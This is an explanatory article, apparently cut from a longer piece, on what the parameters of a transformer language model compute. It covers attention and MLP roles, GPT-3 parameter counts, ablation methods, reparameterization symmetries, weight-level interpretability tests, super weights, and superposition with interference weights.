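# What Specific Parameters of a Large Language Model Compute

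## What are the parts of a GPT-type model for?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its predictions depend on a very long list of numbers called parameters, or weights when they are entries of a matrix. These numbers start out random. A training algorithm then goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives a slightly higher probability to the piece that actually came next in the text.

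Most large language models use the transformer design, in the form that OpenAI's GPT series made standard. GPT-3 is an old model, but its dimensions are public. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced it, lists 96 layers, a vector width of 12,288 and 175 billion parameters. Newer models differ in details but keep the same overall design. Researchers agree on what each kind of part in that design is for, but it is much harder to say what a particular matrix does, let alone a particular number in it. The prompt "The capital of France is", which any competent model continues with "Paris", shows where the difficulty begins.

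### From text to vectors

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them, and the prompt comes out as five, one per word. The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one column of 12,288 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the column for each token $t_i$ and adds a second learned vector $p_i$ that marks the position:

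$$x_i^{0} = W_E[t_i] + p_i$$

The embedding matrix's column for "France" is the same in a wine list and in a peace treaty, so later parts of the model have to compute everything that depends on context.

From here on, each of the five positions carries a running vector, the residual stream. Every part of the model reads from it and adds its own output back. A layer consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (a feed-forward layer, short for multi-layer perceptron), so that layer $l$ updates the vector at position $i$ in two steps:

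$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

(A normalization step rescales the vector each time a part reads it. The equations here leave it out.)

The numbers in these vectors are activations, which the model computes as it processes an input. They change with every prompt, unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training.

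Researchers usually describe an activation vector in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as "this is a country". They generally assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the 12,288-dimensional space, so that the dot product of the vector with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. The idea is older than GPT. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reported that if one takes the learned vector for "Madrid", subtracts "Spain" and adds "France", the nearest word vector is "Paris". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats the difference between the country's vector and the capital's as the direction of a "capital of" feature. The view that large models generally represent features as directions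 is still a hypothesis, but it has a good deal of support.

### Attention heads: where to look and what to copy

The vector at "is" contains no information about France until attention heads add it. Each attention layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads that run in parallel, and each head has its own query, key, value and output matrices, written $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$.

Take one head at the position of "is". The query matrix turns the vector there into a short query vector of 128 numbers. The key matrix turns the vector at every position up to and including "is" into a key vector of the same length. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

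$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{128}}\right)$$

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. It gives later tokens a share of zero. During training the model predicts the next token at every position at once, and without the mask each position would have access to the token it is supposed to predict. So the vector at "France" can use information from "The capital of" but not from "is".

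The remaining two matrices produce what the head adds to the residual stream. $W_V$ compresses the vector at each source position to 128 numbers, $W_O$ expands the result back to 12,288, and the shares weight the sum:

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the four matrices only ever act in pairs. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ determines how much each position contributes. The product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies from a position it attends to, and in what form. These two jobs are strictly separable. One can run a model, record all its attention shares, and run it again with those shares frozen. If the model has only attention layers, and ignoring normalization, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

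The separation can cause errors, which Elhage and colleagues often found in small one-layer models. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". From either "in" or "at", it attends back to "keep" and copies the same information. It therefore makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely in each case, including in the nonsense phrases "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

In *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) give a made-up example of what a head in a larger model might do. In it, nouns attend to the adjectives before them, so that "creature" picks up "fluffy" and "blue". Sanderson and Sun warn that the behaviour of real heads is much harder to parse.

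### MLP layers: transforming one position at a time

After the heads have added their outputs, the MLP layer takes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by an input matrix with 49,152 rows, four times the width of the residual stream, and adds a learned offset called a bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to each of the 49,152 results and multiplies by an output matrix that leads back to 12,288 numbers:

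$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Written out neuron by neuron, the same formula becomes a sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{u=1}^{49{,}152} g(r_u \cdot x + b_u)\, c_u + b_{\text{out}}$$

Neuron $u$ has a row of input weights, $r_u$, and a column of output weights, $c_u$. The row determines which vectors activate the neuron, and the column is the direction the neuron then adds to the residual stream. Some researchers therefore compare the layer to a key-value memory, with the rows as keys and the columns as values.

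*How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) shows how a single neuron could hold a fact, using Michael Jordan and basketball as its example. The same construction works for France. Suppose that the residual stream has one direction for "France", another at right angles to it for "capital of", and a third for "Paris". Let a neuron's input row be the sum of the first two, and its bias −1. If the vector contains both features at strength one, the dot product is 2 and the neuron receives 2 − 1 = 1. If it contains only one of them, the neuron receives 0. Let $g$ be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero (GPT models use a smoother version). The neuron is then active only when both features are present, and if its output column is the "Paris" direction, it adds "Paris" only in that case. A linear neuron without the bias would also add "Paris" to every other mention of France,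 at half the strength.

The equations permit such a neuron, but no one designed one into GPT-3. A trained model may spread the same fact over many neurons, or it may store more features than it has dimensions, so that one neuron is involved in several facts.

### The unembedding

After layer 96, the model discards all the vectors except the one at the last position. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per token in the vocabulary, and its product with that vector gives every token a score, or logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

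$$P(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, x_{\text{last}}^{96})$$

The vector at "is" began as an embedding, and the heads and MLP layers have only added to it. The logit for "Paris" is therefore also a sum, with one term for the original embedding and one for each of GPT-3's 9,216 heads and 96 MLP layers. Ferrando and colleagues give the full decomposition. It shows which parts push directly towards "Paris", but if an early head affects the logit only through a later MLP layer, the effect is counted in the MLP layer's term and not the head's.

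The training algorithm scores each prediction with the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If that token is "Paris" and the logarithm is base 2, the loss is 1 bit when the model gave "Paris" a probability of one half and 2 bits when it gave one quarter. The algorithm adjusts all the parameters together to lower the average loss, which does not reward a clear separation of functions among them.

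### Where GPT-3's parameters are

The dimensions above are enough to count almost every parameter. Each head has four matrices of 128 × 12,288 numbers, about 6.3 million in all. Since 96 heads of size 128 add up to 12,288, the heads in one layer together hold as many numbers as four square matrices of 12,288 × 12,288. Each of the two MLP matrices is four times the size of one of these squares, so together they hold as many numbers as eight squares. Attention therefore has one third of the parameters in each layer, and the MLP has two thirds.

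| Part | Per layer | Whole model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 604 million | 58.0 billion | 33% |
| MLP layers | 1,208 million | 116.0 billion | 66% |
| Token and position embeddings | – | 0.6 billion | under 1% |

Biases and normalization add a few million more parameters. The table counts the token embedding once because GPT models of this family reuse the same matrix, transposed, as the unembedding. Counting it twice would bring the total to about 175.2 billion. The embedding makes up a larger share of small models. In the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768 and 12 layers, it has 38.6 million of about 124 million parameters, or close to a third. This matters because much interpretability research uses models of about that size.

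### What the wiring guarantees and what training fills in

Some facts about the model follow from its equations, without any experiment. The embedding, MLP layers and unembedding treat each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. The model computes its final prediction from the vector at "is", the last position. If it answers "Paris" here and "Rome" when the prompt names Italy, one or more attention heads must have moved information about the country to that position, directly or in stages.

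But this description of the parts is equally true of GPT-3 before its first training step, when the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. The trained and untrained models have identical wiring, so whatever makes one of them answer "Paris" must lie in the values of the parameters, and we can't learn it from the general purpose of each part.

The equations leave room for at least three routes from "France" to "Paris":

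- Heads bring "capital of" to the position of "France". An MLP layer there adds the "Paris" direction, and a later head copies it to "is".
- Heads bring both "France" and "capital of" to the position of "is", and an MLP layer adds "Paris" there.
- A head at "is" attends to "France", and its product $W_O W_V$ itself maps the "France" direction to the "Paris" direction. The association then sits in the attention weights, and no MLP layer has to supply it.

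A model could also use all of these at once, with each contributing part of the logit. The model's answer would be the same, and the textbook description, in which attention moves information and MLP layers transform it, would not change either.

Looking at a single weight also does not show what it is for. An entry in the input matrix of an MLP layer, for example, multiplies one coordinate of the residual stream and adds the result to the input of one neuron. This fully describes the entry's arithmetic, and the same description applies to all 604 million entries in the matrix. It omits which information the coordinate carries on a given prompt and what later parts of the model do with the neuron's output. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes this situation, in which researchers can read out every parameter and record every activation, but the numbers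 still do not amount to an explanation.

The gap is easy to overstate. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent model with downloadable weights, and write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only a description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. However, random text is a lenient comparison, and a neuron is a much larger unit than a weight. In GPT-3, each neuron has 24,576 weights, half in its input row and half in its output column. A description of when the neuron fires doesn't identify which of those weights matter or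 what they are for.

### Ablation and how to score it

Researchers find out which route a model takes by intervening on it. The basic method is ablation, in which they remove a weight or a unit, or fix it at a neutral value, and see what changes. If the model still outputs "Paris" on this prompt after they remove a head, that head was not necessary here, though another part may have compensated for its removal.

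The choice of neutral value matters. Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on some other input. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate resample ablation with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Inserting an MLP layer's output from the Paris prompt into the run on the Rome prompt changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". They also caution that zero ablation can push the model into a state that no real text would produce, in which case researchers may learn little from the damage about what the part normally does.

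One way to score the damage is the rise in cross-entropy loss. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole probability distribution $P$ before the ablation with the distribution $Q$ after it:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance because, as *cross entropy and kl divergence* notes, swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result. Suppose the intact model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest evenly between "a" and "the". After an ablation, "Paris" still has 0.5, but "a" has fallen to 0.125 and "the" has risen to 0.375. The loss on "Paris" is still 1 bit, so it doesn't reflect the change, whereas the KL divergence is about 0.1 bits.

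## What would count as knowing what a parameter computes?

Suppose that a trained model does contain the France neuron from the example above. Someone who asks what this neuron does may want any of four answers:

- the inputs on which it matters, meaning that the model's predictions change if a researcher ablates it (here, texts about the French capital)
- what it reads and writes: it reads "France" together with "capital of", and writes "Paris"
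- what it contributes to one behaviour: on the prompt "The capital of France is", it raises the logit of "Paris" by some amount, which the model may or may not need to get the answer right
- everything it does across all inputs, including any in which France plays no part

Answering one of these four questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. A neuron that lowered the logit of "Lyon" might matter on the same inputs as one that raised the logit of "Paris", but it would add something different. A neuron can also have a clear job in one behaviour and an unrelated job elsewhere, and a researcher who tests it only on capital cities won't notice the second job. The neuron descriptions by Tigges and colleagues predict where a neuron fires, which is weaker than an answer to any of the four questions because later parts of the model may not use what an active neuron adds.

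### Weights, neurons, heads and rank-one pieces

The answer also depends on the unit being explained. The smallest unit is a single weight. In GPT-3, a neuron combines thousands of weights and an attention head combines millions. Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture defines them, but Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports that they often do not have a clear functional role. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses the rows and columns of weight matrices, which are larger than a weight and smaller than a head.

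A rank-one piece need not follow any of these boundaries. It is a matrix $c\,r^{\top}$ made from a direction $r$ that it reads and a direction $c$ that it writes. Applied to a vector $x$, it measures how strongly $r$ is present and returns that multiple of $c$:

$$(c\,r^{\top})\,x = (r \cdot x)\,c$$

If a head's product $W_O W_V$ maps "France" to "Paris", the piece responsible would have the "France" direction as $r$ and the "Paris" direction as $c$. Written as a matrix, that piece has 12,288 × 12,288 entries, about 151 million. If neither direction has a zero coordinate, none of those entries is zero, so the association is spread across all of them even though it is simple to state as one piece.

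### Weights with no meaning of their own

For the query and key weights of a model like GPT-3, one can prove that the single weight is the wrong unit. Take any invertible 128 × 128 matrix $A$. Replace a head's query matrix $W_Q$ by $AW_Q$, and its key matrix $W_K$ by $(A^{-1})^{\top}W_K$. The dot product behind each attention score is then

$$(AW_Q x_i)\cdot\big((A^{-1})^{\top}W_K x_j\big) = x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}\,A^{\top}(A^{-1})^{\top}\,W_K x_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$$

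because $A^{\top}(A^{-1})^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. (Any biases have to change in the same way.) All attention scores stay the same on every possible input, and so does everything the model outputs.

The simplest choice of $A$ doubles all the query weights and halves all the key weights. Other choices mix the 128 rows with one another. Unless column 5,000 of $W_Q$ is all zeros, some choice of $A$ turns its entry in row 1 into 0 and another turns it into −40. Ablating that entry would have no effect in the first version of the model and perhaps a large effect in the second, though the two versions behave identically. The model's behavior therefore doesn't determine what the entry computes. The product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, which Elhage and colleagues singled out, is the same in all versions.

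The value and output matrices have the same freedom, since multiplying $W_V$ by an invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse leaves $W_O W_V$ unchanged. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026), only these changes and reordering the heads leave an attention layer's function intact, apart from rare special cases. Each GPT-3 head still has 16,384 free numbers for its queries and keys, and as many again for its values and outputs.

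Many recent models restrict the query-key freedom through rotary position encoding. They rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, whereas GPT-3 adds a position vector to the embedding. The rotation appears between $A^{\top}$ and $(A^{-1})^{\top}$ in the formula, so these two matrices cancel only if $A$ commutes with the rotation. Tran and colleagues prove that this leaves only matrices that rotate and rescale separate pairs of coordinates. A head of size 128 has 64 pairs with two free numbers each, which gives 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The value-output freedom is unchanged.

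In an MLP, by contrast, mixing the neurons' inputs and undoing the mixture after the nonlinear function $g$ can change the result. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, trace this to $g$ acting on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1, and $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Their outputs are 1 and 0. If we first take the sum and difference of the inputs, we get 0 and 2, which $g$ leaves unchanged. Undoing the mixture then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. One can still reorder the neurons without changing the MLP's output. With this particular $g$, one can also multiply a neuron's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) notes.

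So the model's function determines its neurons as units, but it doesn't determine their individual weights to the same degree, because each input weight multiplies one coordinate of the residual stream, and those coordinates can change too. *ARO* (2026) explains why this is so in models that use RMSNorm, a common normalization step that divides a vector by its overall size. In such a model, one can rotate the entire residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, and the output stays the same. The neuron still reads the same information, but all the numbers in its input row are different.

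The weights of a particular trained model can still be worth studying, because training may have favoured some coordinates over others. Sparse models, whose training forces most weights to zero, are the clearest case. Nearly any rotation would make those zero weights nonzero, so requiring them to be zero largely determines the coordinates.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Even with the unit settled, a single behaviour may have several explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

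They first worked from the network to the algorithm. They took each sub-network that connects the inputs to the output, deleted everything else, and checked whether it still computed XOR. It did in 85 cases. For each of these, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates and found about 536 readings per sub-network, more than 45,000 in all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from formulas to neurons. XOR has more than one formula. For example, "a or b, but not both" is equivalent to "a without b, or b without a". They took two candidate formulas and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with those from a different input and checked that the output changed exactly as it would if they did the same to the matching step of the formula. They found 159 perfect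 matches, including some for each formula.

The raw counts exaggerate the disagreement. Two sub-networks that differ by one connection count as two explanations, and a sub-network that computes XOR in isolation may not be the one the full network uses. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they hold up under interventions inside the full network and still support two different algorithms.

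Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from formulas. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A language model has to do an enormous number of things with the same weights, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations than these toy networks do, but that is only a hope so far. Méloux and colleagues counted 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a somewhat larger MLP that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

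The competing explanations attribute the same inference to different weights. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know which weights carry out the inference, but someone who only wants to predict or steer the model can use any explanation that works.

### Testing one weight at a time

Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim asked when a weight matters and tested this directly on single weights. According to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), their standard was whether one can write a short program that correctly predicts when the weight matters. They reported the results in a workshop paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, and in a fuller version in July 2026.

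For each weight, they ran the model over a body of text twice, once intact and once with the weight set to zero, and measured the KL divergence between the two predictions at every token. They then showed an LLM the places where the divergence was largest and asked it to write a rule as a short Python function that looks at a token and its neighbours and returns true or false. They collected 100 candidate rules per weight and kept the best.

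To score a rule $f$, they ablated the weight everywhere except where the rule holds. Write $L_0$ for the average cross-entropy loss of the intact model, $L_{\varnothing}$ for the loss with the weight ablated everywhere, and $L_f$ for the loss with the weight restored only where the rule holds. The recovery is the share of the damage that this partial restoration repairs:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}$$

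The inverse score uses the opposite arrangement, with the weight restored only where the rule does *not* hold:

$$\text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}$$

Suppose ablating a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. If restoring the weight where the rule holds brings the loss down to 2.342, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else only brings the loss down to 2.348, the inverse is 0.2. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule holds on no more than half of all tokens. The last condition matters because a rule that held on a random half of the text would recover about half of the increase in loss by chance, and one that held nearly everywhere would recover nearly all of it.

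An LLM that writes 100 rules for a weight may find one that fits the sample by chance, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the rules again on text the LLM had not seen. They then repeated this on ten separate held-out samples. They call a weight robustly interpretable only if its held-out score passes the threshold and they are confident that the score exceeds what an uninterpretable weight would get.

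| Model | Training text | Robustly interpretable share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | broad mix of text | 0.4% |

Other published figures for the same test are higher. The workshop paper reports the share of weights that pass on a single held-out sample, which is 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones. The July version's abstract gives 12–31% for the sparse models, which is also too high to be the robust rate and appears to be another count made before the unreliable rules were dropped. The difference matters most for the dense models, where few of the weights that pass once pass reliably. In Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted when the sample changed, compared with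 85–90% in the sparse models. Dense models tend to use each weight for several purposes at once, so a short rule can capture little of what a weight does.

One of the clearest successes is a weight in OpenAI's sparse model that connects coordinate 690 of the residual stream to neuron 1,203 in an MLP layer. Ablating it changes the average loss by only 0.00042, although that is a lot for a single weight. The LLM's rule holds when the current token is "import" or "from", the keywords that begin Python import statements. Restoring the weight only at those tokens recovers 100% of the effect, and restoring it only at all other tokens recovers 0%. The rule therefore describes almost perfectly when the weight matters, but it would be the same whether the weight helped the model predict a module's name or suppressed some other continuation.

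Another neuron in the same model fires mostly on numbers, and each of its nine nonzero input weights received its own rule. Some weights matter on single digits, others on two-digit or three-digit numbers. Someone who looked only at when the neuron fires would call it a digit detector and miss these differences. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that fires on verbs of speech has some weights that raise its activation on "said" and "whispered" and others that lower it on "thought" and "believed". One weight that seems to respond to "would" and "could" fails, with a recovery of 0.27, and 66 of the 86 nonzero input weights have effects too small to analyse.

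The rules can use only tokens within eight positions of the current one, and this limit affects which weights pass. One weight stops the sparse code model from closing a quotation too early. A rule that uses only the current token scores −0.98 on this weight, far below the passing score of 0.75, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. With eight tokens of context, the score rises to 0.83. Other weights may depend on something that no short test on nearby tokens can express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and the method would count them as uninterpretable. The choice of LLM also shifted the share of weights that passed by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how much of any one model people can understand.

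### Super weights

Removing a single weight from a dense model usually makes almost no difference, but a few weights matter a great deal. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model produced gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70% to 35%, about the level of guessing. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text (2 to the power of the loss in bits, so lower is better) rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights lowered accuracy only to 69% and raised perplexity only to 6.1.

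The weight is an output weight of a neuron in an early MLP layer. The neuron's activation is already large, and the weight multiplies it into a huge value at one coordinate of the residual stream. That value persists through the later layers. Yu and colleagues used this spike to find the weight, and the same method found between one and six such weights in each of the other models they list. Without the weight, Llama-7B gives far more probability to punctuation and words like "the". Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the top choice of the model without the weight was "the", at 9%.

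Yu and colleagues also removed the weight but restored the huge activation by hand, which recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The true figure may be lower, because their table appears to contain a copying error. On two of the seven benchmarks, it gives the repaired model the same score as the intact one to two decimal places, while the other five scores are far below the intact model's. Either way, the weight must do more than produce the huge activation.

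A later study, *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives a fuller account of what such a weight does. It examines Llama-2-7B, where many heads direct most of their attention to the first token even when that token has nothing to do with the text. Li and colleagues traced this to neuron 7,890, which fires strongly on the first token and writes mainly to a few coordinates, including 2,533. Yu and colleagues list the model's super weight at these same indices. The neuron responds to the first token because that token can attend only to itself, so its vector is not an average over several tokens and stands out from the rest. After normalization, coordinate 2,533 of the first token's vector is about 263 times the average size. The token's keys in the next layer are then nearly constant, and many heads produce queries that match them. When Li and colleagues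 blocked the eleventh token from attending to earlier ones, it attracted attention in the same way.

On this account, the super weight helps mark the first token as a place where heads can direct attention they don't need elsewhere. That function has little to do with any fact or association, so if a researcher ablates the weight and the model no longer answers "Paris", this is no evidence that the weight stores anything about France.

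Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed in five models that zeroing the weights listed by Yu and colleagues does damage. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights instead, found no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. That doesn't follow, because they chose these weights by size without looking for activation spikes, and the super weight of Llama-7B isn't its largest weight. Their experiments do show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

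Larger units, such as neurons, can be similar weak points. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, 2026) reports that masking 3 to 10 neurons can destroy a model's language ability, and that the critical weights lie almost entirely in the output matrices of MLP layers.

Even a super weight is a single number only because of the choice of coordinates. The Llama models use RMSNorm, so one could rotate the residual stream of Llama-7B without changing its output. The same neuron would then write the same huge vector through thousands of modest weights, and ablating any one of them would do little harm. The direction that the neuron writes is essential to the model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) supports the view that such extreme values line up with single coordinates because of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training) rather than the architecture.

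## Why do most single weights have no clear meaning?

Very few weights in dense models reliably passed Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test. One reason is the free choice of coordinates. Another is that a language model has far more features to represent than it has dimensions. The usual explanation is that the model represents the extra features with overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

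### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has to carry three features, say "France", "Tuesday" and "a bracket is open", through a space with only two dimensions. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another, but they can be 120 degrees apart:

$$u_1=(1,\,0),\qquad u_2=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad u_3=\left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

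The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. Let $W$ be the matrix with these vectors as its columns, and let the next layer read each feature with the same direction that wrote it. The links from the three features to their three outputs are then

$$W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The model needs the links on the diagonal. The six links of −0.5 have no purpose, but the model can't have the diagonal links without them. As a result, an active "France" feature lowers the outputs for "Tuesday" and the bracket.

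If "France" is the only active feature, the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which matches the input. If "France" and "Tuesday" are both active, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. If all three are active, their vectors add up to zero, so the outputs are the same as if none were active.

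Whether the triangle is better than keeping two features at right angles and dropping the third depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability $p$, always at strength 1, and the loss is the total squared error of the outputs. Dropping a feature gives an average error of $p$. The triangle gives an error of 0.5 when exactly two features are active and 3 when all three are, which averages to $1.5p^2(1-p)+3p^3$. If each feature is active 1% of the time, the average error is 0.00015 for the triangle and 0.01 for dropping a feature, so the triangle is about 66 times better. At 60%, the triangle is worse, with an average error of 0.86 compared with 0.6.

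In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks of this form, with an added bias, and found that they learned such arrangements on their own. When features were frequently active, the networks kept only as many as they had dimensions. As features became rarer, the networks stored extra ones as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. In a pentagon, neighbouring features have a positive dot product of 0.31, which a ReLU alone doesn't remove. The networks learned a negative bias that cancels this interference, and longer vectors to make up for what the bias subtracts. Without the ReLU, storing extra features never helps. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

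Large models have many more dimensions. Two random directions in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.009 in size, so any one overlap is slight, but a great many overlaps can occur at once.

The triangle also shows how superposition makes a single weight act on several features at once. The first row of $W$ is 1, −0.5, −0.5, so the first coordinate rises with "France" and falls with each of the other two features. A weight that multiplies this coordinate therefore acts on all three. Rotating the plane doesn't separate the features, because at most one of the three directions can be perpendicular to any axis, so every coordinate mixes at least two features.

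### Polysemantic neurons and shared weights

Neurons are more likely to have a clear meaning than coordinates of the residual stream, because the nonlinear function encourages features to align with individual neurons during training. But if there are more features than neurons, some neurons may have to represent several unrelated features. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In a well-known example from an image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

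Suppose the France neuron from the earlier example also fires on closing brackets in computer code. Its output column then has to push towards both "Paris" and whatever usually follows a bracket, so each of the column's 12,288 weights is a compromise between the two. Other neurons have to cancel the push that doesn't apply to the current text.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives an even simpler case of sharing. A network has to double each of two features but has only one dimension for both. It can represent one feature as positive values and the other as negative values, so that a single weight of 2 doubles both. That weight can't be assigned to either feature alone. When features overlap at other angles, they share weights only in part, and the best value for one feature differs slightly from the best value for another.

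### Virtual weights

Researchers can remove the arbitrary coordinates by multiplying matrices together. If one neuron writes the direction $c$ to the residual stream and a later neuron reads the direction $r$, the direct effect of the first on the second is the dot product $r\cdot c$, called a virtual weight. Rotating the residual stream changes $r$ and $c$ but not their dot product.

Superposition still affects virtual weights. GPT-3 has about 2.5 billion virtual weights that directly connect its 50,257 input tokens to the logits of its output tokens. All of them come from one embedding matrix with 618 million numbers, so training can't set them independently. When training strengthens a useful virtual weight, it also changes others. Virtual weights that exist only because directions overlap, and that are useless or harmful to the model, are called interference weights.

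Anthropic's researchers first saw signs of interference links in the one-layer model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*. To check the explanation, Olah and colleagues went back to the toy networks, where they knew which links should exist. They put 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained two networks from different random starts. The real links were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference links in one were unrelated to those in the other.

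In that toy network, the real links were also mostly the large ones. For a harder case, Olah and colleagues had a network imitate a more complicated set of links among 128 features in 16 dimensions. In this network, real and interference links overlapped in size, as they seemed to in the language model, so no size cutoff could separate them.

Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. The first compares each virtual weight with the value it would have if the model had a separate dimension for every feature, so a weight can be partly real and partly interference. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply to a large model, and they ask readers to treat the note as preliminary.

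### Every link in a one-layer transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) used the second definition in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which appeared in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained a transformer small enough to examine in full. It has one layer, a residual stream of width 256, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 2.9 million parameters. It has no biases or normalization, so every path through it is a product of matrices. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and code.

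In place of the neurons, Turner and colleagues used 4,096 features from a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLP layer with units that are easier to interpret. They then multiplied out the links between tokens, positions, features and logits:

| Link | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
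| Token or position to logit, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through a head | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that set attention scores | 104.9 million |

In total, 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. These virtual weights, together with a correction for the transcoder's errors, reproduce the original model's output exactly.

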